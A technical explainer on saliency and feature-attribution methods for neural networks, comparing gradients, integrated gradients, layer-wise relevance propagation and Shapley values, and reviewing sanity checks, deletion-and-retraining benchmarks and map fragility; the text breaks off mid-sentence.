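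Most of the variance in that classifier's accuracy is therefore unexplained. Portone and colleagues suspect it comes from interactions between weights, which first-order indices leave out. A weight with a negligible first-order index could still matter in combination with others. Total indices would include these interactions but need far more runs. Portone's team also hasn't yet checked whether programming the selected weights more precisely makes the satellite network's output steadier, which would be the most direct test of the ranking.

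The simulator in these experiments gives each weight its own random error, so sorting the runs by one weight leaves the others in random order. The same estimator would not isolate the effect of a single pixel in a collection of photographs. Sorting the photographs by one pixel's brightness also sorts them by the brightness of its neighbours, so that pixel's index would include the effect of the whole region.

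## Sensitivity is not contribution

A bright pixel in a saliency map has a large derivative. It is tempting to conclude that this pixel produced the prediction, but that doesn't follow even for a simple weighted sum. Consider

$$y = 5x_1 + x_2$$

at the point (0, 10), where $y = 10$. The gradient is (5, 1), so the output is five times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. But $x_1$ is 0 and adds nothing to the output. All of the 10 comes from $x_2$.

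An input's contribution is the part of the output value that it accounts for, relative to a reference input. With (0, 0) as the reference, $x_1$ contributes 5 × (0 − 0) = 0 and $x_2$ contributes 1 × (10 − 0) = 10. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) make the same comparison for a linear image classifier in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. A pixel's contribution is its weight times its value, while its sensitivity is the absolute value (or the square) of the weight. If the pixel's value records how strongly a feature is present, they argue, the feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and it is in the image, but sensitivity depends only on the first condition.

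### Saturation

The opposite error is also possible, because an input can produce the whole prediction and have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. Its gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, even though $x$ is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raises $f$ from 0 to 1.

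This flattening is called saturation. The tiny probability gradient of a confident prediction is a similar effect.

Sundararajan and colleagues think that if an input and its reference differ in one feature and give different outputs, any method for dividing a prediction among input features should give that feature a nonzero score. The gradient does not meet this requirement, which they confusingly call "sensitivity".

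### The rooster behind the flowers

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a network that correctly classified a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. They explain that a sensitivity map would highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels to uncover more of the bird would most probably raise the "rooster" score. But the evidence for a rooster in the photograph is the red comb and wattle, not the flowers.

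The 2016 paper has a similar example, a photograph of a scooter in which the derivatives are large on the empty street. Samek and colleagues point out that adding motorbike-like shapes there would certainly increase the score.

Both examples make the distinction between sensitivity and contribution clear, but the explanation of the large derivatives is less certain. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, while painting the rest of a rooster over the flowers would be a large, coordinated change to many pixels. The bright street could also be speckle of the kind SmoothGrad was designed to remove. To test the explanation, someone would have to paint in the missing parts and run the network again.

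### Calculating contributions

The simplest method is gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the value of its input:

$$x_i \,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the correct contributions, 0 and 10, for the weighted sum at (0, 10). For the saturated function at $x = 2$, it gives 2 × 0 = 0, so it doesn't solve the saturation problem.

Biases can also make gradient times input a misleading measure of contribution. The small network from earlier sections has an output of 4 and a gradient of (4, −5) at the point (2, 2). Gradient times input gives 8 and −10, which add up to −2, 6 less than the output. The missing 6 is the second neuron's bias of −3 multiplied by its output weight of −2. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the 2017 paper that introduced the DeepLIFT method, shows that the result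 can also jump. For a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$, the contribution of $x$ is 0 just below $x = 10$ and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output is still close to 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which uses the gradients along the whole straight line from a reference input $\mathbf{x}'$ to the actual input $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}')\big)\, d\alpha$$

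The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the input moved. For the saturated function with a reference of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the contribution is 1, the full increase.

The contributions always add up to $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$, a property called completeness. In the small network, the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 2) is (6, −3) for the first three quarters and (4, −5) for the rest. The average is (5.5, −3.5), so the contributions are 11 and −7, which add up to 4.

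Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct sum, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They also used the method to find a flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms in one molecule had identical contributions despite being bonded to different atoms, because the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms and pairs of atoms.

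Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output without using gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it. It starts with the output value and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among its own inputs, and so on. One of its rules is

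$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k} + \epsilon}\, R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the share of neuron $k$, $x_j$ is the value of neuron $j$ in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With $\epsilon = 0$, the shares in every layer add up to the output.

In the small network at (2, 2), the output of 4 is the sum of 6 from $h_1$ and −2 from $h_2$. The weighted inputs of $h_1$ are 4 and −2, so the rule divides its 6 into 12 and −6. The weighted inputs of $h_2$ are both 2, so the rule divides its −2 into −1 and −1. The totals are 11 and −7, the same as for integrated gradients.

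| Measure at (2, 2) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | −5 | not meaningful |
| Gradient times input | 8 | −10 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 11 | −7 | 4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 11 | −7 | 4 |

The output here is more sensitive to $x_2$, but $x_1$ has the larger contribution.

LRP and integrated gradients don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that have the same output for every input:

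$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At (3, 1), both networks output 1. The rule above gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both because, like the gradient, it depends only on the function and not on how the network computes it.

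### Samek's deletion tests

If a map correctly identifies the evidence for a prediction, destroying the highest-ranked parts of the image should lower the score quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) turned this into a test in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They ranked regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the top 100 one after another with random values, which altered 15.7% of each image. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

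Relevance propagation lowered the score fastest on all three datasets, ahead of the deconvolutional network and the gradient. On one dataset, ranking by sensitivity did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the classifier's derivatives were unreliable on that dataset because its photographs were unlike those in the training data.

In the 2017 paper, Samek and colleagues ran the same kind of test on GoogLeNet with 5,040 images, again putting random values in patches of 9 by 9 pixels. They also tested a convolutional network that sorts documents by topic, deleting the most important words from 4,154 documents by setting their input values to 0. In both tests, the network's performance fell faster when they selected the patches or words by relevance propagation than by sensitivity. In a document about medicine, both methods highlighted "sickness" and "discomfort", but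 only relevance propagation marked "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as evidence *against* the medical topic.

These results support the claim that a saliency map is a poor list of the evidence for a prediction. They are weaker evidence for ranking the methods, because images with random patches are off-distribution inputs, as Sundararajan and colleagues object, and because Samek, Binder and Müller helped invent relevance propagation.

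The sensitivity maps in this comparison also discarded the signs of the derivatives, whereas relevance propagation separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. Deleting regions in the order given by an unsigned ranking will sometimes remove evidence against the class and raise the score, so the missing signs may explain some of the gap. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) found that taking absolute values made the better methods less accurate.

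The 2015 paper says that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem". A derivative gives the effect of changing a pixel's value in a particular direction, while the test replaces that value with an arbitrary one.

In most later comparisons, the plain gradient does badly at this task, but the best method varies. In a test from *Playing the network backward* (2026), where lower scores are better, the gradient scored 5.91, SmoothGrad 5.17, and the best version of relevance propagation 4.43. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noise, thus closed about half the gap between the other two. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the methods to 60 mistakes by language models. Changing the highest-ranked pieces of text corrected all 60 with two versions of relevance propagation and 58 with the gradient, a much smaller difference.

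*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tests explanation methods on data with known logical rules. It ranks integrated gradients in the top three and places the classic version of relevance propagation in the lower part of its ranking. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

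### The choice of reference

Such disagreements arise partly because a contribution depends on the reference. For $y = 5x_1 + x_2$ at (0, 10), the contributions were 0 and 10 with (0, 0) as the reference. If the reference is instead the average data point, (2, 8), then $x_1$ contributes 5 × (0 − 2) = −10 and $x_2$ contributes 1 × (10 − 8) = 2. Now $x_1$ has the larger contribution in magnitude, and it is negative even though raising $x_1$ raises the output. The gradient is (5, 1) in both cases because it does not depend on a reference.

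Integrated gradients always assign a contribution of zero to an input that equals its reference, because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero. The usual reference for images is black, so in a photograph of a black dog, the dog's perfectly black pixels would get a contribution of zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that gives a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone isn't enough, because a tiny adversarial change to a photograph of a microscope could make its "elephant" score zero, and contributions measured against that image would partly reflect the microscope. They note that an image of pure noise would qualify. Other common choices, according to Sarpong and Commey, are the mean of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image.

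The obvious reference doesn't always work best. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, integrated gradients did better with a uniform reference than with a reference of zero, even though the benchmark replaces patches with zeros, which should have given the zero reference an advantage.

Two methods can also disagree when they use the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the entire output of 1. The Shapley value, from game theory, switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averages each input's effect over every order. Whichever input switches last raises the minimum from 0 to 1, and each is last in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan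 and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The paper proves that other sets of requirements do single out integrated gradients, but these proofs only help someone who accepts those requirements, and they don't settle the choice of reference.

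Moving the reference closer to the input gradually turns a contribution into a sensitivity. For a single input, the contribution divided by the distance from the reference is

$$\frac{f(x) - f(x')}{x - x'}$$

and *When Explanations Lie* (2019) notes that this becomes the gradient as $x'$ approaches $x$. For the saturated function at $x = 2$, it is 0.5 with a reference of 0, and 0 with any reference between 1 and 2.

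### What a contribution reveals about local change

A feature's contribution can also mislead about how the output would change if the feature changed. A higher income would not necessarily raise an applicant's loan score further just because income contributed positively to it, and income could still affect the score even if its contribution was zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferring such effects from contributions can be no better than guessing. It cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the result.

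Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means the same as before, except that the reference can be a distribution of inputs, in which case the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over that distribution. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

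With a single input, completeness alone fixes the contribution at $f(x) - f(x')$. These four functions show how little that says about the slope at $x = 2$ when the reference is 0:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Contribution of $x$ | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| $2x - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
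| $x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The output can be flat, rising or falling when an input's contribution is 1, and a contribution of 0 doesn't mean the input has no effect.

The theorem generalises this under two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the model class is flexible enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and follow a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

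Under these assumptions, a model can have any local behaviour near $\mathbf{x}$ together with any value for the input's contribution, because it can bend by the right amount between the neighbourhood and the reference. Suppose someone sees only the contributions and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. In the worst case, the probability of recognising a rising model plus the probability of recognising a falling one is at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

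The gradient does not have this problem for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always distinguishes models whose output changes faster than a given rate from those whose output changes at less than half that rate. Complete and linear methods fail at this because they still depend on the model's behaviour at a distant reference. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too, as it does for the saturated function.

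The result is narrower than the word "impossibility" can make it sound. Integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, although Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But integrated gradients can't reliably be used to answer a question about local change. The theorem also concerns the worst model in a class, and training might rarely produce such models.

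Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies to that last point. One is a calculation for the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of reference distributions, the contribution at $x = 1$ has a different sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time.

The other is an experiment with ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. It compared the actual effect of changing one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range, with what each method suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

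Part of the failure on the tabular data may come from how they used the contributions. They decided whether to raise or lower a feature by checking whether its contribution was above a threshold. This can go wrong even for a linear model if the input is below its reference, as with the −10 for $x_1$ earlier. Their results fit this explanation, since integrated gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum, which no input can be below, than when it was the mean. But both versions often performed close to chance, so this can't be the whole explanation.

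*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem on different grounds. It argues that it is unsurprising that simple scores fail to describe a highly nonlinear model, and presents its own proof that they fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for not suggesting what to do instead.

They do make one suggestion, which is to change the input and run the model many times. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of input, and the question is whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when one input moves within a range $\delta$. Trying $n$ random values never gives a false alarm, and detects a real effect with probability

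$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a more than 90% chance of detection for ten pixels of a watermark.

### Matching the measure to the question

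In *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise properties of geometric spaces from long series of integers. To find out what the networks relied on, they used gradients, SHAP, and permutation importance, which is the loss of performance from shuffling one feature's values. They treat the gradient as a local measure and contrast it with a feature's overall relevance. In some tasks, they found that the network relied on a quantity that only correlates with the property that defines the correct answer.

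A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a sensitivity. To explain why one applicant scored lower than another, an auditor needs a contribution, with the higher-scoring applicant as the reference.

| Question | Suitable measure | What the analyst must choose |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly would this applicant's score rise if income rose slightly? | Input gradient | The output and the units |
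| What would the score be if income were £10,000 higher? | Running the network with that change | The change, and whether other inputs change with it |
| How much of the gap between this applicant's score and another's comes from income? | Integrated gradients or another complete method | The other applicant and the method |
| How much of the variation in scores across all applicants comes from income? | Sobol index | The distribution of applicants |

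## Whether a gradient map shows what the network learned

People often take a saliency map as evidence of what a network learned. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a tumour, for example, may conclude that the network has learned to recognise tumours. That conclusion is justified only if three things are true. The map has to depend on the weights that training produced. The network's predictions have to depend on the bright pixels. And those predictions have to determine the network's gradients, because otherwise two networks that classify every image identically could have different maps.

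### Scrambling the weights

If a map shows what a network learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps. Second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that looks the same with real and shuffled labels can't show the relationship between images and labels.

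The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, but the guided backpropagation maps did not. On Inception v3, they hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation combines the usual ReLU rule with that of the deconvolutional network, so it passes a signal back through a neuron only if the neuron was on and the signal is positive. In the small network from earlier, it gives (6, −3) at (2, 2), where the true gradient is (4, −5), and (0, 0) at (1, 3), where the gradient is (−2, −2).

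With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been scrambled. Rankings by absolute value also stayed similar to the original ones, but the signs became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately.

Two unrelated gradients can give similar maps when each is multiplied by the same image. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are exactly 0, like the background of a handwritten digit, and we multiply the image by two independent random gradients. Both products are 0 at those pixels. If we rank the pixels by the absolute value of each product, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.98. If we keep the signs, the correlation is about 0. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random vectors and concluded that the image dominates the product, especially when much of the image is blank.

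Passing these tests is only weak evidence that a gradient map shows what the network learned. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and printed the result as an image would also pass both.

Even the gradient of an untrained network can look meaningful. For example, a network could slide a filter with arbitrary weights 0.5 and −0.2 along a row of black pixels (0) followed by bright ones (9), apply ReLU, and add up the feature map to get the output. The derivative is 0 for the black pixels, 0.5 for the first bright pixel and 0.3 for the bright pixels after it, so the edge stands out without any training. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for images. In a network with one convolutional layer, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which neurons around it are on, and that pattern changes at edges. They also found that some methods' maps look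 strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't involve a network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tasks used in the sanity checks confound the results, so some of the original conclusions may be artefacts. For example, if each image contains a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so two very different networks could have similar maps even if the method reflects each network's weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes more narrowly that a failed test applies only to the combination of method, network and task tested, and doesn't prove that the method ignores weights in general.

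Despite the criticism of the tests, guided backpropagation is still a poor debugging tool. Finding a fault in a network requires a map that changes when the network does, and Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps barely changed in any of the architectures and datasets they tried. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all the methods that leave backpropagation unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

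More recently, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to HiT, a vision transformer that produces its own saliency maps. The maps changed a lot, and the paper treats this as evidence that they show what the model sees. The test doesn't establish this, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong patches. The experiment also doesn't show how input gradients behave in vision transformers.

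### Deleting the marked pixels and retraining

In Samek's deletion tests, the score could drop because evidence was lost or because the damaged image was unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.5%.

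They therefore added retraining to the test and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour, trained a new network from scratch, and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeated each training run five times. If the map marks the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall sharply.

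The method was checked on artificial data in which four of the 16 inputs were informative. The inputs were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all the useless inputs were gone.

The table shows the accuracy after deleting the top 90% of pixels.

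| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels deleted | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Mean squared gradient over noisy copies | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Variance of the gradient over noisy copies | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Hooker and colleagues found that deleting pixels in the order given by the gradient did less damage than deleting them at random. People usually quote this result, but it ranked pixels by their signed derivatives, so deleting the top 90% kept the pixels with the most negative derivatives, and the output may be very sensitive to those. When they squared the derivatives, which ranks pixels in the same order as a saliency map, deleting the top-ranked pixels did slightly more damage than deleting pixels at random, which is still a poor result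 for a method that requires a trained network.

The methods in the last two rows seem to work very well. They differ only by the square of the mean gradient, which Hooker and colleagues suggest is often small. That would explain why the two behave so similarly. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why either works so well, but they noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image.

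That difference in shape may account for much of the improvement. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026), Song, Cha and Seo compared two ways of deleting pixels without using any information about the network. Deleting a random 90% of the pixels in a dataset of bird photographs left a retrained network with 62.0% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it with 5.3%. A large rectangle can remove the bird entirely, whereas scattered deletions leave some pixels from every part of it.

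They then blurred existing maps before ranking the pixels. A blur that uses only the map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three deletion levels. It also improved the results in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce other biases. Some of the differences were small and the comparisons aren't independent, but nearly all of them went in the same direction.

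Another problem with ROAR is that it measures which parts of the images hold information about the label, and these may not be the parts a particular network uses. A simplified version of a counterexample from Song and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose an image has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the correct label is the colour of the first. A badly trained network uses only the second pixel. An accurate map of that network marks the second pixel, but deleting it leaves the label readable, so a retrained network scores 100% and the map appears worthless. If a map always marks the first pixel, whatever the network, deleting that pixel reduces the retrained network's accuracy to 50%, and the map gets the best possible score.

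*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) objects that a retrained network can use the positions of the deleted pixels as a cue. For example, if a map traces a bird perfectly, deleting the pixels it highlights would leave a bird-shaped hole that the new network could learn to recognise.

### Images with a known answer

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, began with a variant of ROAR. They ranked pixels by the size of the derivative, trained one network on images that kept only the top $k$% and another on images that kept only the bottom $k$%, and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means the top-ranked pixels are more useful for classification than the bottom-ranked ones.

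For ordinary ResNets trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful than those with the largest. For a fully connected network trained on house numbers, the difference was positive throughout. For one trained on pictures of clothing, ranking pixels by their derivatives was mostly no better than ranking them at random.

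The shape of the retained region could affect this test too. If the largest derivatives cluster together and the smallest are spread over the image, the bottom-ranked pixels may do better because they cover more of it. To avoid this problem, the researchers also built images in which they knew where the evidence was.

Each BlockMNIST image is two blocks tall. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern with diagonal lines in every image. The blocks are stacked in random order. Networks trained on these images classified 99.99% of new ones correctly, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks relied on the digit. But their gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

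Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient map for one image highlights places where the evidence can appear in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this by training networks on images in which the digit was always above the pattern. The gradient maps then highlighted the digit and mostly left the pattern dark.

A network with ten inputs shows why this happens. In each example, one of the first five inputs is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are 0. This network classifies every example correctly:

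$$f(\mathbf{x}) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

If $x_3 = 1$ and all other inputs are 0, the output is 1, and all of it comes from $x_3$. But the gradient is 1 for each of the first five inputs and 0 for the other five. It correctly excludes the five inputs that never affect the output, but it doesn't show that only $x_3$ contributed in this case.

Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have the same flaw. For data of this kind with a little noise, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large in every position where the evidence could appear. Their proof doesn't establish that training always finds this classifier, but in their experiment with 10,000 hidden neurons, the trained network had equal gradients in all five positions.

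The gradient still measures sensitivity correctly here. Raising $x_1$ from 0 would raise the output, just as drawing part of a digit over the pattern might affect a BlockMNIST network. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network needed $x_1$ for this prediction. Gradient times input, with zero as the reference, would give all the credit to $x_3$.

### Clearer maps from adversarial training

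In the same study, adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, produced much better maps. On BlockMNIST, the maps highlighted only the digit. On the real datasets, the top-ranked pixels were consistently more useful than the bottom-ranked ones, and training against larger attacks widened the gap. On house numbers with 10% of the pixels kept, the adversarially trained networks beat the ordinary ones by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points on this measure.

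The ten-input example suggests why. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.35, the limit that Shah and colleagues used for this kind of data. Lowering all five relevant inputs changes the sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, and the network gets the answer wrong. Now consider a network that ignores small values:

$$f_r(\mathbf{x}) = 2\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\text{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.5)\big]$$

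When $x_3 = 1$ and the rest are 0, the output is again 1, but the gradient is 2 for $x_3$ and 0 for every other input. The attacker can lower $x_3$ to 0.65, which reduces the output to 0.3, but the answer is still correct. Changes of 0.35 to the other inputs have no effect.

The two networks agree on all the original examples, and ordinary training does not particularly favor the second. Adversarial training does, because an attacker can exploit every unnecessary derivative. Shah and colleagues leave open whether this explanation holds for larger networks.

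A map that is easier to read may also be less informative about the particular network. Srinivas and Fleuret trained four networks on the same small photographs. One was ordinary, one had the extra training term that makes logits reflect how typical an image is of its class, one had a term with the opposite effect, and one had a penalty on large gradients. They used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's mean colour, and tested the ordinary network on all the altered images.

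The gradients of the second and fourth networks identified pixels unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This is useful if the aim is to find unimportant pixels. But it means a map can do well on such a test by locating the object, which almost any good classifier would rely on, without revealing anything specific to the network under study.

### Identical predictions, different gradients

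Suppose an auditor can test a classifier on any image and see every probability. Would that be enough to determine its saliency maps? For maps based on a single logit, it would not, because adding the same function $g(\mathbf{x})$ to every logit $z_k$ changes the logit gradients but, as noted earlier, not the probabilities. The new probability of class $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{z_i + g}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{z_i}}{e^g \sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_i$$

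because the factor $e^g$ cancels.

The freedom this gives is easy to underestimate. To give class $c$ any chosen map $\mathbf{v}$, set

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x} - z_c(\mathbf{x})$$

The new logit for class $c$ is $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, so its gradient is $\mathbf{v}$ for every image. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a drawing of a stethoscope, the saliency map for that class always shows a stethoscope, even though the network's predictions are exactly the same as before.

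*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce such a pair of networks unintentionally, but ordinary training makes large differences of this kind unlikely. The usual training loss has a derivative of $p_k - 1$ for the correct class's logit and $p_k$ for each of the others. These derivatives add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the last layer's weights over all classes at its initial value. Weight decay, which is commonly added to shrink the weights steadily, moves that sum towards zero. Apart from a constant, the average logit then stays close to zero for every input, so a large $g$ is unlikely. Other training methods don't necessarily preserve the sum, and anyone who edits the network afterwards can add any $g$.

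This may be one reason logit gradients work better in practice than the argument suggests. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) evaluates explanation methods using backdoors, which are planted patterns that trigger a chosen prediction. In its tests, gradient-based methods gave noticeably different results for logits and probabilities, and logits led to better localisation. Srinivas and Fleuret, however, advise against logit gradients unless the network has had special training.

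The difference between two logits avoids this problem, as the earlier "cat" and "dog" example showed. The probabilities determine it completely:

$$z_c - z_k = \log p_c - \log p_k$$

Two networks that give exactly the same probabilities around an image therefore have the same gradient for this difference. But an auditor can check only a finite number of images to a limited precision, and could miss a tiny ripple like the earlier $0.01\sin(1000x)$.

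### Speckled and fragile maps

Such ripples arise easily in deep ReLU networks. Consider a layer that computes

$$t(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

Between 0 and 1, this function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two peaks, and a third copy produces four. With ten copies, the function has 1,024 straight pieces, each about 0.001 wide, with slopes that alternate between +1,024 and −1,024. If a network adds a thousandth of this zigzag to its output, no prediction changes by more than 0.001, but two inputs 0.001 apart can have derivatives that differ by about 2.

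Training is unlikely to produce anything this regular, but each layer of a deep network can add new bends to the function, and the slope on one side of a bend may have little to do with the slope on the other. This effect, known as shattered gradients, is consistent with the rapid swings that Smilkov and colleagues saw in individual derivatives when they added faint noise to a photograph.

Max pooling can also make neighbouring pixels look unrelated. It passes the derivative back only to the largest value in each block, so two pixels of nearly the same colour can have very different derivatives.

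The speckle in a map can therefore be an accurate description of the function rather than a computational error, because the function's slope can change over distances too small to matter for the prediction.

The same bends make maps fragile. In the small network, moving from (1.99, 1) to (2.01, 1) switches on the second hidden neuron:

| Point | Output | Gradient | Input with the larger derivative |
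|---|---|---|---|
| (1.99, 1) | 8.94 | (6, −3) | $x_1$ |
| (2.01, 1) | 9.04 | (4, −5) | $x_2$ |

The output changes by about 1%, but the ranking of the inputs reverses. An image classifier has a huge number of neurons, many of which may be close to switching, so a small change to every pixel could alter the map much more.

An attacker can search for such a change deliberately. If $\mathbf{m}$ is the map the attacker wants, one approach is to look for the small perturbation $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that minimises

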